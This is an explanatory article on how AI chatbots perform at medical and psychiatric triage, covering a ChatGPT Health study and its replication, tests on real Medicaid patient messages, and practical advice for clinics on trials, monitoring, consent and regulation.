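A nurse can check a flag against the patient's own words, but when someone at home asks a chatbot whether a symptom can wait, usually nobody else sees the answer, so the chatbot's mistakes have to be found in testing. The best-known test so far was published in Nature Medicine in February 2026 and drew alarmed headlines. A replication has since changed how its main figure should be interpreted.

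### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for health questions, to a limited group of users on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later, as reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as lab results and vital signs. They ran each of the resulting 60 vignettes 16 times, varying the patient's race and gender, whether a friend or relative had played down the problem, and whether there was a barrier to care. Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution, gives lack of insurance or transport as examples of such barriers in *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

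ChatGPT Health had to answer with one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency room now). Three physicians set the correct answers from clinical guidelines, and they agreed closely (kappa 0.90). They accepted either of two neighbouring letters for half of the vignettes, and the table covers the other half.

| Right answer | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
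|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency room now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The widely reported 51.6% is the share of emergency responses in which ChatGPT Health rated the case too low, 33 of 64. All 64 concern two patients, each in two versions. One is a 36-year-old having an asthma attack, and the other is a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes and ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. After a reviewer pointed out how few emergencies there were, the researchers added a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, and ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency room in all 128 responses to those cases. Over all six patients, the share rated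 too low would be 17%.

ChatGPT Health often named the danger in its written explanations and then advised waiting. The asthma patient had used a rescue inhaler four times, could blow out only about 60% of their usual best, and had raised carbon dioxide in the blood, which in asthma can mean the patient is getting too tired to breathe. ChatGPT Health described the carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor ventilation, added that the patient could still speak in full sentences, and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In the diabetes case, some explanations correctly identified ketoacidosis and still gave the same advice. A simple rule could catch the diabetes error by flagging any explanation that mentions ketoacidosis but recommends less than emergency care.

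Some press coverage overstated the results. Medical Brief's *ChatGPT Health fails to ID emergencies* (2026) quotes an outside researcher as saying that 64.8% of safe patients were told to seek immediate care. Those patients did get advice that was too urgent, but it was typically to book an appointment, and Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health sent none of the patients without an emergency to the emergency room. The Medical Brief article also says that a friend's reassurance made the chatbot nearly 12 times more likely to downplay symptoms. That figure is an odds ratio for any change of advice in the borderline cases, towards either more or less urgent care. Such changes rose from 3.3% of answers to 13.3%, and only 21 of the 40 total changes were towards less urgent care.

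### Which details made the crisis banner disappear

ChatGPT is supposed to show a "Help is available" banner with a link to the 988 line when it detects a risk of suicide. In one vignette, a 27-year-old wrote about thinking of taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 runs of the version with symptoms only and in none of the 16 runs of the version that included normal lab results. The version with lab results also added vital signs, an examination finding and a line saying that the results had just appeared in the patient's portal, so the lab values may not have been the only cause of the difference.

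A reviewer asked whether this was a quirk of one vignette. Ramaswamy and colleagues then tested seven suicide scenarios in both versions.

| Scenario | Method of suicide mentioned | Banner, with test results | Banner, symptoms only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts of taking pills | Yes | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| New parent who isn't sleeping | Yes | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| First suicidal thoughts, under acute stress | Yes | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
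| After losing a job | No | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| After antidepressants failed | No | 16 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| While drinking | No | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Wishing not to wake up | No | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses. Adding test results removed it in one scenario and made it more common in another, so normal lab values don't consistently suppress it.

The researchers' claim that the banner was inverted relative to risk, appearing more reliably for people who hadn't named a method, is too strong. It appeared in 17% of responses when the patient named a method, 24% when a patient with active suicidal thoughts named none, and 6% when the patient only wished not to wake up. Nearly all of the banners came from two scenarios. The paper also classifies some scenarios inconsistently, listing the drinking scenario without a method in one place and with one in another.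 Even if the banner wasn't inverted, it is a serious problem that a safety feature appeared in fewer than a fifth of such conversations, and that no one can identify why it appeared when it did.

ChatGPT Health's written advice on mental health was much better, and only 1 of 64 responses was not urgent enough. The banner is a separate part of the product, so testing the model's answers alone would have missed the banner's fault.

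### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold" and gave a misleading picture of real use. According to Medical Economics, the company reasoned that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which the user can answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people could use it at the time.

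OpenAI has since changed the models. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a panel of physicians preferred the answers of GPT-5.5 Instant, the free model from May, to answers that other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access. The panel also found fewer missed warning signs in the model's answers. In monitored live health conversations, the share of responses flagged for a factual problem fell 71% over two months. The post gives no figures for emergencies or for the crisis banner. Monitoring for factual errors would probably miss the asthma failure, because everything ChatGPT Health wrote about that patient's breathing could be true and its advice to wait could still be wrong.

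### Repeating the test in different formats

Researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney tested OpenAI's objection. The earlier comparison of natural and forced answers came from their first study, which used their own scenarios. Its most striking result came from a single asthma case, which they gave to five models 25 times in each format. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 0 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. The count rose from 4 to 25 for GPT-5.2 and from 6 to 25 for Gemini 3 Flash. Both Claude models correctly recommended emergency care in every run in both formats.

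The second study in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* complicates this apparent defence of chatbots. The team gave six models the 60 original vignettes in four formats, without the variations in race or circumstances. A physician checked that the versions in patients' language kept the same facts. Two LLMs converted the free-text answers to letters.

| Format | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies rated too low |
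|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, one letter plus explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, one letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Using patients' wording didn't help on its own. It did worst with a free answer and best with a forced letter. The 50% in the third row is almost the same as the original headline figure, but the judges gave every one of those answers a C. The typical advice was to be seen the same day and go to the emergency room if a certain sign appeared. The scale has no letter for "today", so the judges had to choose between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours" (C).

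About 60% of the free answers made the advice depend on something the patient had yet to check or report, and 37% asked a question. OpenAI is right that a single-message test counts such a reply as the final answer, when in real use it would start a conversation. But nobody in either study let the conversation continue, so there is no evidence that it would have ended well. The Macquarie team suggests scripting the patient's replies in advance, which would let researchers test this without an LLM playing the patient.

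The headline rate comes from four vignettes, and ChatGPT Health got only one of their basic versions wrong, so the rate isn't a reliable estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. The replication also couldn't test ChatGPT Health directly, because OpenAI didn't offer it in Australia.

Some findings still hold. When the asthma patient reported only symptoms, ChatGPT Health rated the case too low in 15 of 16 runs, and the six other models mostly did the same in every format. The physician who audited the replication thought C was a reasonable answer, so this result may reflect disagreement among doctors about the right standard. The diabetes case is harder to excuse. With test results included, ChatGPT Health advised waiting in 5 of 16 runs, although the medical facts of the emergency were identical in all 16. Each variation was run only once, so nobody can tell whether the patient's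 race or circumstances affected the advice or whether the answers vary from run to run. The replication didn't test the banner, so the original result about it stands for the product as it was in January.

### Psychiatric emergencies

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, with psychiatric messages and the same kind of four-level scale. GPT-5.4 wrote 112 psychiatric cases, one psychiatrist checked them, and Claude Opus 4.6 turned them into messages from patients or relatives. The chatbots rated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%) too low, but with so few distinct cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 16%.

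All 23 got the next level down, assessment within 24 to 48 hours. In many cases the chatbot's explanation described a severe decline but cited the absence of a textbook sign, such as active suicidal intent or violence. ChatGPT Health had used the asthma patient's full sentences in the same way. A builder could test for this pattern with cases that are dangerous even though the best-known warning sign is missing.

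Of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent, and the chatbots were right on only about 20% of cases that needed an assessment within a week. An answer that is too urgent may send a member of the public on an unnecessary trip. In a clinic's inbox, such errors would push so many messages into the urgent queue that the real emergencies would have to wait. Clinicians also found the cases difficult, with pairs of them agreeing on 63% of ratings.

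Each message contained every fact needed for the right answer, and the typical one was 564 words long. Patients rarely write like that.

### What happens with real messages

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, used 2,000 text messages, averaging 28 words, that Medicaid patients in Virginia, Washington and Ohio had sent to their care teams. Three physicians read each message without seeing any software output and found a hazard, such as a metabolic emergency or worsening drug use, in 165 of them (8.2%). The physicians agreed well (kappa 0.82). The team gave the same messages to three strong LLMs of the time, with instructions to put safety first and escalate when in doubt. It also tested the models on 41 scenarios that physicians had written.

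| Model | Hazards caught, physicians' scenarios | Hazards caught, real messages | Real harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 32% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82% | 30% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 2% | 0.5% |

Giving the models eight similar labelled messages as examples raised the first two to 100% on the scenarios but lowered both on the real messages. A developer who tested only on the scenarios would have thought the problem was solved.

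Basu and colleagues attribute the gap to language, since the real messages had a lower reading level and far more slang. Language probably explains part of it, but physicians wrote a hazard into two-thirds of the scenarios, and they tend to make such hazards recognisable. The study can't separate the two explanations. The models also returned only a yes or a no, so the team couldn't lower the cut-off to catch more hazards. Asking for a probability or a rating from 1 to 10 would make that possible. Newer models have since replaced all three and may do better.

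None of the 217 ways of letting the tools vote or the 156 ways of chaining two of them reached 80% on both sensitivity and specificity. The researchers therefore recommend using software only as a first screen, with clinicians reading whatever it flags. As a first screen, a simple word-count model caught 85.5% of hazards and flagged 729 of every 1,000 messages. Sending clinicians every message flagged by at least two of the 13 tools caught 94% of hazards and flagged 878 per 1,000.

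These screens are less useful than their sensitivity suggests. A clinic that picked 73% of its messages at random would catch 73% of the hazards on average, so the first screen adds about 13 percentage points over random selection. The second saves staff from reading 244 of the 2,000 messages, but 10 of those contained a hazard, and few clinics would accept leaving them unread.

### Reading order and response time

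Cerebral's crisis alert had a much easier target. It saved time by changing the order in which specialists read messages. Swaminathan and colleagues reported that specialists typically triaged crisis messages within 8 to 13 minutes of receipt, compared with 9 hours before the alert.

Reordering messages by urgency makes patients wait longer if the system misses their urgent messages, and a clinic can estimate this delay beforehand. Suppose 200 messages build up overnight and a nurse reads 40 an hour. In arrival order, an urgent message waits 2 hours 30 minutes on average. The table compares two invented systems, the second with roughly the same results as GPT-5.5 on the Medicaid messages.

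| System | Flagged urgent messages wait | Missed urgent messages wait | Average for all urgent messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | – | – | 2 h 30 min |
| Flags 20 messages, catches 80% of urgent ones | 15 min | 2 h 45 min | 45 min |
| Flags 30 messages, catches 32% of urgent ones | 23 min | 2 h 53 min | 2 h 5 min |

With the second system, two-thirds of urgent patients wait longer than they would with no software. The clinic should know this before choosing to use it. The clinic can limit the harm by setting a maximum wait, such as three hours, for every message regardless of its score.

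### A silent trial

A silent trial on live messages has to run long enough to collect a useful number of urgent ones. If 1% of messages are urgent and the clinic gets 500 a day, 20 working days will bring in 10,000 messages, about 100 of them urgent.

Checking the messages a system flags is easier than finding the urgent ones it misses. Suppose the system flags 500 of 10,000 messages, and 60 of the flagged messages are urgent. To estimate how many it missed, a clinician reads a random 500 of the other 9,500 and finds 2 urgent ones. That suggests 38 missed messages in total and a sensitivity of 61%. But with a count of only 2, the true number missed could be anywhere from about 5 to 137, which puts the sensitivity between 30% and 93%. Reading only a few hundred unflagged messages is therefore not enough to tell a good system from a bad one. It is more efficient to read extra messages from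 just below the cut-off, where misses are most likely, along with a smaller random sample of the rest.

The trial should include the parts of the product that patients would see. The banner results are a reason to test every automatic response on the same message with and without a lab result, a list of medicines or a forwarded appointment letter, since real messages contain all of these.

### What staff do with a flag

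A person should read the patient's message itself before anyone acts on a flag or dismisses it. The nurse should check cases even when the software reports high confidence, because stated confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the chatbots reported high confidence in 96% of answers, including all 23 missed emergencies. ChatGPT Health's average confidence was 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong, and that small difference disappeared when the researchers compared answers to the same vignette.

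Each level of urgency needs a deadline and a named role. For example, a clinic might require a phone call within 30 minutes for a possible emergency and a reply the same day for a new symptom. Staff should also know what to do if the patient doesn't pick up, such as trying a second number, then the emergency contact, then deciding with a senior clinician whether to ask for a welfare check. The software should log when a person first opened the message, because an alert sent within seconds can still go unread for hours.

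Many messages arrive when the clinic is closed. A clinic that wants the software to raise alarms at night has to pay for someone to answer them. If nobody is on call, the software shouldn't promise a response, and a frightened patient can easily read an automatic "Thank you, we've received your message" as a promise. The page where patients write can show everyone emergency and crisis numbers and the clinic's reading hours, so that patients whose messages the software fails to flag see them too. When the software does flag a message, the portal can also show a more direct notice, with a far lower cut-off than the one for calling a doctor at night.

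### Monitoring after launch

When a provider replaces a model, the new version may not be better at everything. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared older and newer models in four families. The newer Gemini Pro was 25 points more accurate overall, but its sensitivity to emergencies was 3.6 points lower. The newer Claude Sonnet was 5.4 points less accurate overall, but its sensitivity was 7.1 points higher. The test included 28 emergency cases, so these changes in sensitivity amount to one or two cases and could be chance. Still, they show why a clinic can't use overall accuracy to judge how well a model catches emergencies.

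The clinic should keep a fixed set of labelled messages, including plenty of urgent ones, and test every update on it before accepting the update. Suppose the set has 200 urgent messages, and the new version misses 14 that the old one caught but catches 4 that the old one missed. McNemar's test gives (14 − 4)² ÷ 18, or 5.6, which is above the 5% significance threshold of 3.84. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, and the clinic should keep the old version. However, the old version may not stay available for long. When Weilnhammer and colleagues tried in August to repeat some failed trials from March, two of the models were no longer available from the service they had used. A contract should therefore guarantee notice of changes and a period in which both versions run.

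A fixed test set can't show when patients start writing about something new, such as a new drug or a flu outbreak, but the clinic can watch for such changes by counting flags each week. If it gets 2,500 messages a week and the software normally flags 5%, it should expect about 125 flags, give or take 22 by chance. A week with 170 flags means either the messages or the software has changed, and someone should read a sample to find out which.

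### Consent and correction

Patients who write to ask for a repeat prescription don't expect a computer to estimate how depressed they are. A clinic should tell them in plain words what the software looks for, who sees the result and whether it goes into the record, and let them refuse without losing access to the portal. The clinic would still read messages from patients who refuse, in order of arrival.

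Health in ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched across the US in July, is one example of how to handle consent. By default, it asks before using a person's connected medical records in a conversation, though users can choose "always allow", and many probably do. They can disconnect their records at any time, and OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days. But anything that has already entered a conversation stays there until the user deletes the conversation. A clinic has the same problem if a score has been copied into a doctor's note, so it should decide in advance which copies it will delete when a patient withdraws consent.

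The same product lets users remove conditions that no longer apply and add missing ones. An inference is harder to correct because the patient may never have seen it. An inferred label such as "possible depression" should therefore stay out of the permanent record until a clinician has talked to the patient. If the patient disputes the label, the clinic should remove it, note the error for the next evaluation, and keep it out of later scores.

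### What the law says

Illinois has gone furthest in regulating this kind of software. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, governs therapy and psychotherapy services. Licensed professionals may not let AI detect emotions or mental states, make therapeutic decisions on its own or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. AI may write treatment plans only if the professional reviews and approves them. Professionals need the client's written consent to use AI on a recorded or transcribed session. AI may also analyse anonymised data for trends in clients' progress if a professional reviews the results. A text-therapy company that scored each client's mood from messages would clearly risk violating the act. It is less clear whether the ban covers software that reads a primary care inbox, where most messages have nothing to do with therapy.

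The European Union's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, meaning data about physical or behavioural characteristics such as a face. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices exclude sentiment analysis of written text from this definition because the words of a message aren't biometric data. Under the same guidelines, software that inferred mood from typing rhythm would be covered. Text analysis can still count as high-risk under the act if it is part of an emergency healthcare triage system.

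In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision software as a medical device. Federal law exempts software that advises health professionals if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on them. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA asks developers to describe the software's logic, data and validation in plain language, and to point out missing information about the patient. An alert that shows only a score, such as "0.82", would be unlikely to qualify. Urgent alerts may not qualify even with a good explanation, because the FDA reasons that someone making a time-critical decision may not have time to review it. The exemption doesn't cover software that tells patients directly how urgently they need care.
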